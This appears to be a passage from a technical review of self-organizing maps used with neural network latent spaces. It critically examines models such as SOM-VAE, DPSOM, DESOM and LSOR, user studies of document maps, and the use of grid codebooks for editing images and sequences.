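A harder test used the Lorenz system, a set of three equations whose solution circles one point for a while and then switches unpredictably to circling another. Fortuin and colleagues defined interpretability as agreement with these two states. They measured how much the assigned cell varied within stretches of 100 time steps. When the system stayed in one state, SOM-VAE's assignments varied little, while those of k-means often varied a lot. SOM-VAE also had higher purity than k-means (0.979 against 0.956) and much higher NMI (0.577 against 0.249).

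Some of this gap comes from how many cells each method used. Two states carry at most one bit of information. If 64 equally used cells identified the state perfectly, their entropy would be 6 bits and the NMI only 2/(1 + 6) = 0.29, so k-means was already near the maximum for such a partition. SOM-VAE's score of 0.577 requires a cell entropy below 2.5 bits, equivalent to fewer than six equally used cells. Ignoring small fluctuations is an advantage when only the two states matter. But NMI again does not measure how the cells are arranged, and no person had to interpret anything.

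The third test used intensive care records, with 7,000 stays for training and 3,600 for testing. The labels were the worst physiology score in the following 6, 12 or 24 hours. The score is the sum of points for abnormal values of seven measurements, such as temperature and sodium. For the 24-hour label, NMI was 0.0366 for k-means, 0.0354 for SOM-VAE and 0.0421 for SOM-VAE with the Markov model. SOM-VAE alone was thus no better than k-means, and the improvement came from the Markov model's terms for time.

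The maps look more promising than these numbers. Cells with high future scores formed compact regions, which the researchers did not see with k-means or the VQ-VAE. High-risk patients appeared near both the left and right edges, with low sodium more common on one side and high potassium on the other. The researchers suggest these could be subtypes of the high-risk state. A grid can reveal this sort of pattern, which an unordered list of clusters would hide, although the researchers judged it by eye.

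### Soft assignments

The same group soon replaced the model's hard choice of a single winner. *DPSOM* (Manduchi, Hüser and colleagues, 2019) gives each latent vector a probability of belonging to every prototype, with lower probabilities for more distant prototypes. It also uses a true variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over latent vectors. The group points out that SOM-VAE, despite its name, is in practice an ordinary autoencoder.

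In the simplest version of their formula, the weight of a prototype at distance d is 1/(1 + d²), and dividing by the total turns the weights into probabilities. Prototypes at distances 1 and 3 get weights of 0.5 and 0.1, so their probabilities are 83% and 17%. Training then works with two opposing terms:

- The clustering term squares the probabilities, rescales them and uses the result as a target. Leaving aside a correction for cluster size, the target here is 96% and 4%, so the vector moves towards a clear choice.
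- The grid term, −Σⱼ sⱼ Σₑ log sₑ, is large when a prototype j has a high probability sⱼ but a grid neighbour e has a low one. It spreads probability over adjacent cells.

The weight β of the grid term can be set to zero, which removes the grid and keeps everything else. This is the comparison that was missing for SOM-VAE. With 64 prototypes, the results were:

| Model | MNIST purity | MNIST NMI | Fashion purity | Fashion NMI |
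|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPSOM | 0.968 | 0.701 | 0.779 | 0.562 |
| Without the grid term | 0.965 | 0.701 | 0.770 | 0.563 |
| Ordinary autoencoder instead of variational | 0.813 | 0.561 | 0.730 | 0.530 |

The grid barely raises these scores and doesn't lower them. The type of autoencoder affects them far more. Manduchi and colleagues present the grid term as a way to improve interpretability without harming the clusters, which fits their figures better than the earlier claim that a grid improves the clustering.

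They also computed Moran's index, which does depend on the grid. This statistic from geography is high when neighbouring places have similar values. For the average physiology score of the patients in each cell, the index rose as they raised β from 0 to 10, 50 and 100. Training had not used the scores, so the grid term did bring medically similar cells together. All four maps came from the same random starting point, so the size of the effect in other runs is unknown.

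The time-series version, T-DPSOM, adds a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and predicts the next latent vector, and a penalty for large jumps in latent space. On 10,559 intensive-care stays, with a 16-by-16 grid, NMI between the clusters and the worst score in the next 24 hours was 0.112, against 0.097 for k-means, 0.092 for the static DPSOM and 0.082 for SOM-VAE. As before, the gain over k-means appeared only when the model accounted for time. T-DPSOM also predicted the last six hours of measurements with a mean squared error of 0.0049, compared with 0.0081 for SOM-VAE, but these forecasts use the continuous latent vectors and do not need the grid.

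The probabilities help users because the display can shade every cell where a patient might plausibly belong. A finer grid needed only modestly more computation. Training took 1.7 times as long with 400 prototypes as with 16, and the full model with 256 prototypes took 28 minutes on one graphics card.

### Does joint training improve the map's order?

None of these experiments directly compares the order of a jointly trained map with that of a post hoc one. The work on DESOM does. Forest, Lebbah and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Embedded SOM*, use a simpler loss:

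L = ‖x − x̂_e‖² + γ Σₖ A(k∗, k) ‖z_e − w_k‖²

DESOM's decoder reconstructs only from the continuous vector z_e. Its neighbourhood function A is bell-shaped and shrinks during training, as in Kohonen's algorithm, whereas SOM-VAE always uses the same four neighbours. DESOM also has no stopped gradient, so neighbouring prototypes influence the encoder's training too. Early in training, each input's latent vector is pulled toward nearly every prototype, but by the end it is pulled only toward the winner.

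The 2019 experiments compared DESOM with an autoencoder trained first and a SOM fitted afterwards. All maps had 64 prototypes, and the third data set consisted of 10,000 news stories described by word frequencies. The NMI scores were:

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | News stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means on the raw data | 0.571 | 0.512 | 0.427 |
| Autoencoder, then standard SOM | 0.616 | 0.531 | 0.235 |
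| Autoencoder, then SOM trained by gradient descent | 0.661 | 0.539 | 0.306 |
| DESOM | 0.657 | 0.538 | 0.381 |

Joint training made no real difference on the images. It helped on the news stories, where the autoencoder alone did badly, but k-means on the raw data did better still. On MNIST, how the post hoc map was fitted mattered more than joint training. Both research groups found that a SOM trained with Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, beat one from a common software package. If they had compared joint training only with that package, an improvement due to the optimiser would have looked like a benefit of joint training.

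*Deep embedded self-organizing maps for joint representation learning and topology-preserving clustering* (Forest, Lebbah and colleagues, 2021) compared DESOM, which trains the map and autoencoder together, with a map fitted afterwards to an ordinary autoencoder and another fitted to the autoencoder from a finished DESOM. In latent space, DESOM had far lower quantization error and topographic error (a measure of the map's order) than the map on the ordinary autoencoder. The map fitted to DESOM's autoencoder did about as well as DESOM, so the improvement comes from the latent space that joint training produces.

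The lower quantization error is partly suspect because it depends on scale. If the encoder shrank every latent vector to a tenth of its length and the prototypes shrank with them, the SOM loss would fall a hundredfold, and the decoder could undo the shrinkage by multiplying by ten. This would lower the joint training loss without improving the map. Topographic error and the topographic product do not depend on scale, and the topographic product was also closer to zero for DESOM on every data set. These two measures are better evidence that the latent space became more suitable for a flat grid.

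The map's order is also specific to the new latent space. When Forest and colleagues decoded the prototypes and measured the map against the original data, DESOM was generally less accurate and less ordered than a plain SOM, except on the news stories. This need not be a defect, since distances between raw images are a poor guide to resemblance, but joint training achieves its order partly by changing which inputs count as close.

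The weight γ on the SOM loss has to be small. On MNIST, purity was 0.934 at γ = 0.001, 0.810 at γ = 1 and 0.114 at γ = 10. The last value is about what a map would score if it put all ten digits in one cell. At high weights, training mainly reduces the SOM loss, which is easier to reduce, and does little to improve reconstruction. During a run, topographic error dropped quickly and then rose again as the neighbourhood shrank, so stopping early would have given a better-ordered map but worse clusters and reconstructions.

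Limiting the latent space to two dimensions, to match the flat grid, lowered purity on MNIST from 0.931 with ten dimensions to 0.768. On the news stories, two dimensions worked best, so the effect of using only two depends on how many independent ways the data vary.

In the 2021 article's measurements on MNIST, training the autoencoder and SOM jointly as DESOM took four minutes, the same total as training them separately at two minutes each. The article nevertheless presents the lack of a separate pretraining stage as a way to cut training time.

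Joint training did help when the researchers merged the 64 prototypes into as many groups as there were classes. With hierarchical clustering, the jointly trained map's groups matched the true classes for 57% of Fashion-MNIST images, compared with 48% for the post hoc map. On MNIST the scores were 81% and 79%, a difference within the variation between runs.

Later users mostly applied the model to new data. *Mapping the Diversity of Galaxy Spectra with Deep Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2021) trained a DESOM with 225 prototypes on 782,389 spectra. *Self-Supervised Clustering on Image-Subtracted Data with Deep-Embedded Self-Organizing Map* (2022) describes both a jointly and a separately trained version for astronomical images. Recent work has not settled on joint training. For example, the 2026 face map of Londei and colleagues was trained after the network.

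### A rule without an energy function

An energy function is a single quantity that training lowers at every step, as a ball loses height when it rolls downhill. Kohonen's rule appears to have one, the sum in DESOM's second term:

E = Σᵢ Σₖ A(k∗ᵢ, k) ‖xᵢ − w_k‖²

As long as every winner stays the same, Kohonen's rule does follow the downward slope of E. The trouble comes when a point changes winner. Take a chain of prototypes at 0, 2 and 10, with neighbourhood values of 1 for the winner, 0.5 for its immediate neighbours and 0 further away. The point x = 1 is equally far from the first two prototypes, so the slightest movement decides which of them wins:

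- If prototype 1 wins, the point contributes 1 × 1² + 0.5 × 1² = 1.5.
- If prototype 2 wins, it contributes 0.5 × 1² + 1 × 1² + 0.5 × 9² = 42, because prototype 3 is now a neighbour of the winner.

In k-means only the winner counts, so the contribution is 1 either way and there is no jump. With a neighbourhood, a step that lowers E for the current winners can raise it sharply once the winners change. Ubukata and colleagues, citing a 1992 analysis by Erwin, Obermayer and Schulten, explain that the classical rule does not in general follow the slope of any single function because of these jumps at cell borders. DESOM holds the winners fixed during each training step and then recomputes them, which does not avoid the problem.

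In 1999, Tom Heskes changed how the winner is chosen. Each point goes to the prototype j with the lowest neighbourhood-weighted cost,

Σₖ h(j, k) ‖x − w_k‖²,

where the weights h(j, k) are the neighbourhood values divided by their sum. The choice of winner and the movement of the prototypes now lower the same quantity, and at a border the two costs are equal, so there is no jump.

The winner may no longer be the nearest prototype, though. In the example, the costs of x = 1 are 1.5/1.5 = 1 for prototype 1 and 42/2 = 21 for prototype 2. The border between their cells moves from 1 to about 4.5, and a point exactly at prototype 2 is assigned to prototype 1. Looking for the closest prototype on such a map will therefore sometimes give the wrong cell. The direct calculation is also slower, because it compares every data point with every pair of prototypes. A later reformulation by Heskes removed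 most of that extra computation.

The 2026 method of Ubukata and colleagues takes another approach. It gives each data point i its own position vᵢ on the grid, which can lie between the fixed positions rⱼ of the prototypes, and minimises

J = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ (‖xᵢ − wⱼ‖² + γ‖vᵢ − rⱼ‖²) + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ ln pᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the share of point i assigned to prototype j, and λ controls how widely the shares spread. Training repeatedly sets vᵢ to the share-weighted average of the grid positions, sets wⱼ to the share-weighted average of the data, and recomputes the shares. Each step has an exact solution, so J never rises. If γ is zero, the grid has no influence, and as λ also approaches zero, the method becomes k-means.

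Suppose a point halfway between prototypes 1 and 6 in the previous section's folded chain belongs equally to both. Its average grid position is again 3.5, which is 2.5 steps from each prototype, so the γ term adds a penalty of 2.5²γ, or 6.25γ. Assigning the point entirely to one prototype removes this penalty but also loses a spreading bonus of 0.69λ. If we count only these two prototypes, choosing a single end of the chain therefore gives a lower loss whenever γ is greater than about 0.11λ.

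On the 16 data sets from the previous section, the method had the best average rank for trustworthiness and continuity (1.56), followed by the generative topographic map (2.31). The batch SOM was fourth (3.38). The method's lead was statistically significant only over the batch SOM and a simple linear projection. It also handled grids of 250,000 prototypes, while the others ran out of memory at 90,000. But a readable map has only a few hundred prototypes, and at 256 the batch SOM was more than twice as fast per step. Ubukata and colleagues fitted all these maps to fixed data, so it remains untested whether a proper energy function would make joint training with an encoder more stable.

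### What each kind of map describes

Joint training shapes the representation to fit the map. If the digits 4 and 9 occupy adjacent regions of a DESOM map, the encoder may have placed them together because they look alike, or because doing so reduced the grid term in the loss. The map alone doesn't show which. Training the same network without the grid term (γ = 0) and comparing the distance between the two digits in each version would help distinguish these explanations.

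This may not matter to someone building a new tool, such as a display for an intensive-care ward. The network and the map will be used together, so the map describes the representation in use, and it helps if that representation fits a flat grid.

The difference between training a map jointly and fitting one afterwards matters much more to someone who wants to understand an existing network. They need a post hoc map, because training a replacement with a SOM loss would produce a more orderly map of a different network. They also need to know how the existing network was trained. DESOM, for example, trains its autoencoder jointly with a SOM, so a map fitted to that autoencoder afterwards reflects the order created by joint training.

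## Do neighbouring cells mean similar things to people?

An ordered map puts similar latent vectors in neighbouring cells. A person may or may not find the corresponding inputs similar, depending on what distance in the latent space measures, and a network can do its task well with very different distances.

Suppose an autoencoder for faces stores lighting in one coordinate, from 0 (dark) to 10 (bright), and smiling in another, from 0 to 1. A smiling face in bright light is at (10, 1). An unsmiling face in the same light is at (10, 0), only 1 away, while a smiling face in the dark is at (0, 1), which is 10 away. A SOM of this space would group faces by lighting. Now multiply the smile coordinate by 20 and have the decoder divide it by 20. The autoencoder produces the same images as before, but the unsmiling face is now 20 away from the bright smiling face, so the dark smiling face, still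 10 away, is closer. Stretching the axes unequally can therefore change a face's nearest neighbour without changing the information the network represents, although rotating them preserves all distances.

People also judge similarity differently depending on their purpose. Two faces can be similar in age but not in expression, and no single distance suits both comparisons. Evidence that neighbouring cells share a meaning therefore has to come from outside the latent space, for example from labels not used in training, structures that experts drew up, or how well people perform with the map.

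### Brain scans in order of ageing

In *LSOR*, Ouyang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) report one of the clearest matches between a map and outside labels. They jointly trained an autoencoder and a map on 2,389 brain scans from 632 people, some healthy and others with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. The encoder turns each scan into 1,024 numbers, and the map has 32 prototypes on a 4-by-8 grid.

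Training did not use anyone's age, diagnosis or test results. After training, the researchers averaged these values within each cell and used distance correlation, which is 0 for independent quantities and at most 1, to measure how strongly the averages depended on grid position. The correlation was 0.92 for age, 0.94 for the share of people with Alzheimer's or progressive impairment, and 0.91 for the score on a cognitive test. The brains of older and more impaired people were towards the lower right of the grid.

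The training loss pushed the model towards this order, however. Everyone in the study had at least two scans. For scans with latent vectors z_u and z_v, taken Δt years apart, the yearly change is Δz = (z_v − z_u)/Δt. Each cell keeps a running average Δg of the changes that start in it, and one term of the loss compares the directions of the two:

L_dir = 1 − cos θ(Δz, Δg)

This term is 0 when a person's brain changes in the same direction as the cell's average, 1 when the directions are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. Much of the change between two scans of the same adult comes from ageing or disease, so the term encourages the latent space to represent ageing as a consistent direction. The experiment is good evidence that joint training can build a readable order into a map, but weak evidence that this order would appear without the term, because Ouyang and colleagues did not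 compare the grid with one trained without it.

Averaging about 75 scans per cell also makes the order look much cleaner than it is for individuals. If the average cognitive score rose by one point per column across eight columns, and individual scores within each cell had a standard deviation of 7, the ordinary correlation between column and cell average would be about 0.94, but the correlation between column and individual score would be only about 0.31. In the real data, a small network given all 1,024 latent numbers explained only 32% of the variance in individual scores.

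The prediction tests also compare LSOR with methods that have no map:

| Representation | Accuracy in telling stable from progressive impairment | Variance explained in cognitive score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 62.6% | 26% |
| LSSL (repeated scans, no map) | 69.4% | 29% |
| LNE (repeated scans, no map) | 70.6% | 30% |
| LSOR (repeated scans and map) | 69.8% | 32% |

Most of the improvement over the autoencoder seems to come from learning from repeated scans, since the two other methods that do this come close to LSOR or match it.

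The grid's order also needs careful interpretation, because scans moved to the right with age in healthy people and did so faster in people with Alzheimer's. A scan far to the right could therefore come from an old healthy person or a younger person with the disease. The researchers call the order "brain age", which is more accurate than calling it age or illness.

### Locating concepts in a trained network

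In *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps*, Mathieu d'Aquin fits a 15-by-15 map to each layer of networks that have already been trained. One network predicts from a painter's biography whether any major museum shows the painter's work, with 72.6% accuracy. The data also include facts that the network did not receive as labels, such as whether the painter was French.

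For each layer, d'Aquin calculates the share of all painters that falls in each of the 225 cells, Q(k), and the share of French painters that does, P(k). The relative entropy between the two is

D = Σₖ P(k) · ln(P(k)/Q(k))

D is 0 if French painters are spread over the map in the same way as other painters, and it grows as French painters concentrate in cells that the others rarely occupy.

D'Aquin chose relative entropy from four candidate measures by assuming that the concepts a network is trained to predict, here "in a major museum" and "not in a major museum", should be better represented in layers closer to the output. Relative entropy was the only candidate that behaved consistently for both classes, and it rose from 0.039 in the first layer to 0.52 in the last. The assumption is reasonable for these classes because the last layer has to separate them. But these results can't confirm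 the assumption, because the measure was chosen to fit it, and a concept like "French painter" need not follow the same pattern.

By this measure, "painters from Florence" stood out in the last layer, which might mean the network relies on that information. "Painters from New York City" stood out in the first layer, perhaps only because their biographies use a different vocabulary. In a second network, which estimates people's ages from photographs, ethnicity scored higher than gender on average. D'Aquin acknowledges that this could reflect different age distributions among the ethnic groups in the data.

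Another problem with comparing concepts is that small groups score highly by chance. Only 151 of about 23,800 painters were French, fewer than the map's 225 cells. If painters in general occupied all the cells equally, 151 painters picked at random would score about 0.8 on average, more than either museum class scored in any layer. Thirty random painters, the minimum category size in one of d'Aquin's comparisons, would score at least ln(225/30) = 2.0, the score if each landed in a different cell. The real maps were not evenly occupied, so the exact figures would differ, but a fair comparison needs a baseline from random groups of the same size, which d'Aquin does not report. Comparing the same concept across layers is less affected, because the group's size stays the same.

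Relative entropy and the other three candidates ignore where the cells lie on the grid, as do purity and NMI. An unordered k-means codebook with 225 clusters could serve the same purpose. The only evidence about neighbouring cells comes from the pictures of the maps. In the last layer's map, French painters seem to gather in the lower right corner. Moran's index could test that impression because it compares adjacent cells. Manduchi and colleagues applied it to the severity of patients' illness.

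### Maps of the medical literature

Experts have tested some very large maps of medical research, but these maps are built from document terms rather than a neural network's latent space. Indexers tag each article in MEDLINE, a database of medical research, with terms from a controlled vocabulary, the Medical Subject Headings (MeSH). An article's vector has one yes-or-no entry per term, so every coordinate already has a meaning that people gave it, which should make meaningful neighbours easier to find than in a latent space.

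In *Validating the knowledge represented by a self-organizing map*, Amos, Lee and colleagues (2024) used a 350-by-350 map of 33.4 million articles and 29,917 terms. They located on the map each article cited in ten editions of a standard psychiatry textbook, published between 1967 and 2017. They ran k-means on the articles' grid positions, which produced six clusters. After inspecting the most common terms and the best-matching articles, they named the clusters neuropsychiatry, social psychiatry, administrative psychiatry, child psychiatry, general or adult psychiatry, and psychoanalytic psychotherapy.

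The clusters stayed in similar places across the editions, even though on average only 26% of the indexed references carried over from one edition to the next. This suggests the map places the same kind of material consistently. The six clusters may still not be natural divisions, because k-means splits any set of points into compact groups, even points spread evenly over a square. Some articles also fit their cluster names only loosely. A paper on detoxifying heroin addicts is among the best matches for social psychiatry, and one on personality disorders and depression appears under both social psychiatry and psychoanalytic psychotherapy.

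The textbook arranges much of its material by diagnosis, but the map has no separate regions for psychotic illnesses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders such as depression. Amos and colleagues suggest that changes in psychiatric diagnosis over the fifty years may have blurred such regions, and they claim only that the map agrees with the textbook at a high level of abstraction.

A stricter test would check whether sections that the textbook itself groups together land in nearby cells. *Improving Self-Organizing Information Maps as Navigational Tools* (Lin, Brusilovsky and He, 2011) had already proposed such a test and applied it to 714 sections from four information retrieval textbooks. With a single book, adding certain richer features to the keywords describing each section brought the map significantly closer to the book's organisation. When several books were mapped together, this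 advantage disappeared, which the researchers attribute to differences in terminology between the books. The same mapping method can therefore match human organisation well or badly, depending on the vectors it receives.

MeSH is a hierarchy, in which "Infections" contains "Bacterial infections", for example, so it offers another expert structure to test against. Amos (2026), in *A Feature-Major Codebook for Memory-Efficient Sparse-Binary Self-Organizing Maps*, lists that test as a companion paper in preparation. Amos does say that recovery of the coarse structure stops improving at quite small map sizes, because a flat grid cannot hold a hierarchy that keeps branching. If every topic had ten subtopics, there would be 10,000 of them four levels down, but the number of grid positions within a given distance of a cell grows only with the square of that distance.

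Amos gives the example of CAR-T therapy, which treats cancer with modified immune cells. A 50-by-50 map correctly places this research next to other cancer immunotherapy. But each cell holds about 12,000 articles on average, so lymphoma trials, myeloma trials and work on side effects all fall into one or two cells. The neighbouring cells therefore help people find the field but are little use for distinguishing the lines of research within it.

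### How people perform with maps

Agreement with labels or textbooks does not guarantee that anyone can find their way around a map. Chen, Houston and colleagues (1998), in *Internet browsing and searching*, compared a SOM of entertainment web pages with Yahoo's directory of the same pages. Participants looked for any page that interested them using one tool, and then tried to find that page again using the other. Baeza-Yates and Ribeiro-Neto (1999), in *Modern Information Retrieval*, give the results:

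| First tool | Found an interesting page | Found it again with the other tool |
|---|---|---|
| SOM | 11 of 15 | 8 of 11, using Yahoo |
| Yahoo | 14 of 16 | 2 of 14, using the SOM |

The difference in the first search is small enough to be chance. The second is much larger, and chance alone would produce a difference that large only about once in 200 experiments. Participants chose their own pages, so the two groups were not looking for the same things, but the map still seems to have been much worse for finding a known page. Chen and colleagues concluded that it suited casual browsing better than search.

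The labels may explain part of this. Many participants found the map's single-word labels misleading. For example, they took a region called "BILL" to be about a person when it was about money. People had organised and named the categories in Yahoo's directory, so the experiment compared labels as well as layouts.

A study of *Newsmap*, an online news browser that combines an alphabetical list of categories with a SOM, had a more favourable result. It compared the two displays and found that the map's visual cues could improve users' performance. The map may be more useful alongside a list than in place of one.

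Skupin, Biberstine and Börner (2013), in *Visualizing the Topical Structure of the Medical Sciences*, tested how experts understood a map of about two million medical articles. They gave ten people about half an hour to mark their own research areas and six other areas of science on a poster of the map. All but one marked roughly the same part, from the lower left to the middle, as genetics or something similar. Two participants with less biomedical expertise produced rather similar maps overall. Their markings of other areas differed considerably, and one expert objected that terms such as "HIV" and "Virus replication" should have been close to virology. The study had no other display for comparison and no correct answers to check the markings against, so it shows some shared understanding of the map but not whether a SOM helped to produce it.

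People may like a map without understanding where it puts things. Lin and colleagues report that in an earlier study of an educational library, students used the map four times as much as ordinary search. Yet some were puzzled to find consecutive sections of the same book far apart, which is the kind of tear that the continuity metric measures. According to the review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), people prefer displays that "catch the eye", and this preference is influenced by how well a display separates classes. People may therefore like a map with cleanly separated colours whether or not the separation is real.

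All of these studies used maps of documents. A brief literature search found no experiment that tested people on a SOM of a neural network's latent space. In *Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)* (2025), participants guided a classifier's training through a picture of its latent space, but the picture was not a SOM. The claim that people can read a latent-space SOM therefore rests on outside labels and researchers' own impressions, including the compact regions of high-risk patients in SOM-VAE's intensive-care maps.

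### What labels and thumbnails hide

Users of a map look at labels, colours and example images, each of which can make a cell seem more uniform than it is. They rarely look at the latent vectors.

On Skupin and colleagues' map, each cell takes its label from the term with the largest weight in its prototype, and adjacent cells with the same label merge into one region. The researchers followed a path of 36 cells from "Blood Pressure" through "Obesity" to "Exercise". The top term accounted for only about 10% to 20% of a cell's total weight, and near the borders between regions the second term was almost as strong. The poster also had no room to label 26% of the top-level regions.

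A majority label can hide an almost even split. Martins and Vossen (2026), in *Queryable Self-Organizing Maps*, mapped census records without using income, then labelled regions of the map by their most common income group. Two regions, of 1,332 and 1,425 people, are labelled ">50K" (income above $50,000), but the paper describes both majorities as slight. The smaller region would get this label even if only 667 people earned more than $50,000 and 665 did not.

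Majority labels can also make neighbouring cells look more or less alike than they are. If 51% of the faces in one cell are smiling and 49% in the next, the cells get different labels although they barely differ. If the shares are 95% and 51%, both cells are labelled "smiling" despite the large difference. Shading each cell by its share of smiling faces would avoid both errors.

*TaBIIC2* (d'Aquin, 2026) describes a tool that sorts table records into concepts and handles the mismatch differently. The tool finds the most frequent value in each cell, then regroups the records so that each group contains all the records with that value and no others. This makes the label correct, but the group no longer matches the cell, so the map's neighbourhoods do not automatically apply to it.

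Thumbnails present a similar problem when they show only the inputs closest to a prototype. Ouyang and colleagues illustrate each cell of their brain map with the average of the 20 scans nearest to its prototype. With about 75 scans per cell, the picture of a typical cell would leave out nearly three quarters of its scans. Averaging also removes most of the differences between the 20 scans used. The pictures show the brain's fluid-filled ventricles enlarging smoothly from left to right across the map, but an individual scan from a cell could look quite different from that cell's picture.

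Decoding the prototypes can exaggerate smoothness too, because the neighbourhood function pulls adjacent prototypes together. For example, a map might have two cells with equally many inputs, all at 0 in one cell and all at 10 in the other. If each cell's inputs count half as much for its neighbour, the batch rule puts the prototypes at (0 + 0.5 × 10)/1.5 = 3.3 and (10 + 0.5 × 0)/1.5 = 6.7, so they are only 3.3 apart while the inputs are 10 apart. Even at the narrowest width Kohonen recommends, where a neighbour counts for about 14%, the prototypes are 7.6 apart. Images decoded from them would show a gradual transition that does not exist in the data.

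An odd-one-out test could measure how much thumbnails exaggerate the similarity between neighbouring cells. Participants would see three images, two from adjacent cells and one from a distant cell, without the grid or any labels, and try to pick out the distant one. They would be right a third of the time by guessing. The images should first be random inputs held out from training, and then the usual thumbnails. If people were right 80% of the time with thumbnails but only 45% with random inputs, the thumbnails would be making neighbouring cells look much more alike than they are.

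Running the same test on k-means clusters, treating clusters with the closest centres as neighbours, would show whether the grid contributes anything. To compare complete displays, researchers could use the study design from *DendroMap* (2022), in which 20 participants each browsed images with two displays. Each person saw a different set of images with each display, and the researchers varied the order, so that practice or familiarity with the images would not favour either display.

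## How can the map be used to edit a representation?

A user can edit a representation by moving it towards an interesting cell on the map and decoding the result. One way is to replace its code with a neighbouring one on the grid. Another is to keep the latent vector continuous and change its distances to chosen prototypes. Neither method necessarily needs the grid, because distances in latent space also show which prototypes are nearby.

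### What a grid costs a codebook

The codebook autoencoders of Irie and colleagues represent an image with many codes rather than a single cell. A 32-by-32-pixel photograph becomes an 8-by-8 array whose 64 entries are each the number of one of 512 prototypes. Editing the image means changing some of these numbers and using the decoder to turn the new array into a picture.

Arranging the codebook on a grid cost almost no accuracy. The table gives the reconstruction loss, in thousandths, on held-out images from CIFAR-10 (small photographs), ImageNet (larger photographs) and a mixture of human and animal faces:

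| Codebook | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unordered | 51.9 | 23.0 | 1.86 |
| Grid, equal pull on all close neighbours | 52.1 | 23.5 | 1.73 |
| Grid, bell-shaped neighbourhood | 51.8 | 23.2 | 1.75 |

The differences are about the size of the variation between runs, which is unsurprising because late training is effectively k-means.

The grid also made training less sensitive to poor settings. An unordered codebook keeps two running averages for each prototype, the sum of the vectors assigned to it and the count of those vectors, and divides the sum by the count. Common implementations start the count at 0. If no vectors are assigned to a prototype in the first batch, the software divides by about 0.00001 instead of 0, which places the prototype roughly 100,000 times too far from the origin. With this setting, one group of ten CIFAR-10 runs had an average loss of 148.7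 and another had 52.1. When the software also skipped prototypes with no assigned vectors, the loss was 148.8, and starting the count at 1 lowered it only to 68.3.

With the grid, the loss stayed at about 52 under all these settings, because each winning prototype also moves its neighbours, including those that win no inputs. But an unordered codebook that starts the count at 1 and updates every prototype reaches a loss of 51.9, so the grid protects against a mistake that programmers can also avoid directly.

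Its effect on speed was small. On CIFAR-10, the version with equal pull took 2,500 steps to come within 20% of its final loss, while the unordered codebook took 3,700. To come within 10%, they took 5,200 and 5,400 steps, respectively.

### Shifting every code by one step

Irie and colleagues tested whether neighbouring prototypes on the grid could replace one another by moving all the codes of an image the same number of steps along both grid axes. A shift of 1, for example, replaces the prototype in row 3, column 7 with the one in row 4, column 8. They used a larger autoencoder, trained on ImageNet, that represents each image with a coarse array of 1,024 codes and a fine array of 4,096. They shifted both arrays.

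The images kept their content but became noisier as the shift grew. When the researchers added the same offset to the code numbers of an unordered codebook, even an offset of 1 turned the images into noise.

The codes that can be shifted this way mostly describe colours rather than objects. When Irie and colleagues filled a whole array with one code and decoded it, they mostly got a colour, and similar colours formed clusters on the grid. Shifting only the coarse array gradually changed an image's hue and brightness. A person could perhaps use such a map to recolour a picture, but not to turn a dog into a cat. The researchers acknowledge that the features are low-level and expect a map of more meaningful codes to be more interesting.

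The comparison with the unordered codebook is weak because its numbering is arbitrary. Suppose codes 1 to 4 represent brightness values of 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2. Adding 1 to the first code changes the brightness from 0.9 to 0.1, although code 3, at 0.8, is a close substitute. Renumbering the codes from dark to light would make the same shift almost harmless without changing the encoder, the decoder or any prototype. The test therefore confirms that grid positions carry information about similarity, but not that an ordered codebook tolerates edits better.

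A fair control would replace each code in the unordered codebook with the closest other prototype in latent space. For 512 prototypes, this means calculating 130,816 distances, which is almost instant on a computer.

The grid might still have an advantage in this comparison. Nearest-prototype replacements can go in different directions, so one patch of the image might become lighter and the next darker. A shared grid step could lighten them all, if the step has the same effect everywhere on the map. But adding the same small vector to each code's prototype and then looking up the nearest code can also move codes in a shared direction, without a grid. A full test would include this method too.

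### Swapping nearby codes without a grid

In *Image Tokenizer Needs Post-Training*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a test close to the fair control, though for a different purpose. Image generators that produce codes one after another sometimes pick a wrong one, and the researchers wanted to know how well decoders tolerate such errors. They replaced 50% to 90% of the codes in each image, choosing each replacement at random from the original code's 200 to 360 nearest neighbours in latent space, with the number of neighbours scaled to the size of the codebook.

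They scored the results by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. Here are five of the eleven autoencoders they tested:

| Autoencoder | Codes | FID, original codes | FID, most codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBQ | 8,192 | 1.87 | 19.62 |
| LlamaGen | 16,384 | 2.19 | 13.12 |
| XQGAN | 4,096 | 0.91 | 6.98 |
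| TiTok | 8,192 | 1.03 | 3.55 |
| RobusTok | 4,096 | 1.02 | 2.28 |

Even the images with the worst of these scores are far from noise. The paper lists an FID of 18.65 for new images from VQGAN, an older image generator, so those images are about as far from real photographs as the IBQ images after the swaps. The swaps were also much rougher than a single step to the closest prototype. Entries in an unordered codebook can therefore be replaced with little damage to the image if the replacements are close in latent space, and the noise that Irie and colleagues saw probably came mainly from the arbitrary numbering.

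The large differences between autoencoders suggest that tolerance of swapped codes depends heavily on how the network was trained. Qiu and colleagues built RobusTok from XQGAN and trained its decoder on some images whose codes they had swapped. Its FID after replacement is about a third of XQGAN's at the same codebook size. None of the eleven codebooks had a grid, so grid order could still help further.

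### Steering a sequence by grid distance

A generator of movement or music produces a sequence of codes, which gives a person more to steer than a single image does. *SOM-VQ* (Londei, Lanzieri and Benati, 2026) places 1,024 codes on a 32-by-32 grid so that a person can steer the sequence. A reference dance traces a path over the grid. A person can make the new dance follow the reference by choosing codes close to that path, or diverge from it by choosing codes further away.

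Each input updates the codebook in two steps. Kohonen's rule first moves the winner 20% of the way to the input and its grid neighbours somewhat less. The winner then moves another 5% of the remaining distance. If the winner and an adjacent prototype both start at 0 and the input is 1, the winner moves to 0.2 and then to 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.24, while the adjacent prototype moves to 0.12. The neighbourhood width stays at one grid step until the end of training, so adjacent prototypes keep moving about half as far as the winner. At the narrowest width Kohonen recommends, they would move only 14% as far. The wider neighbourhood therefore makes the prototypes exaggerate the smoothness of the data even more.

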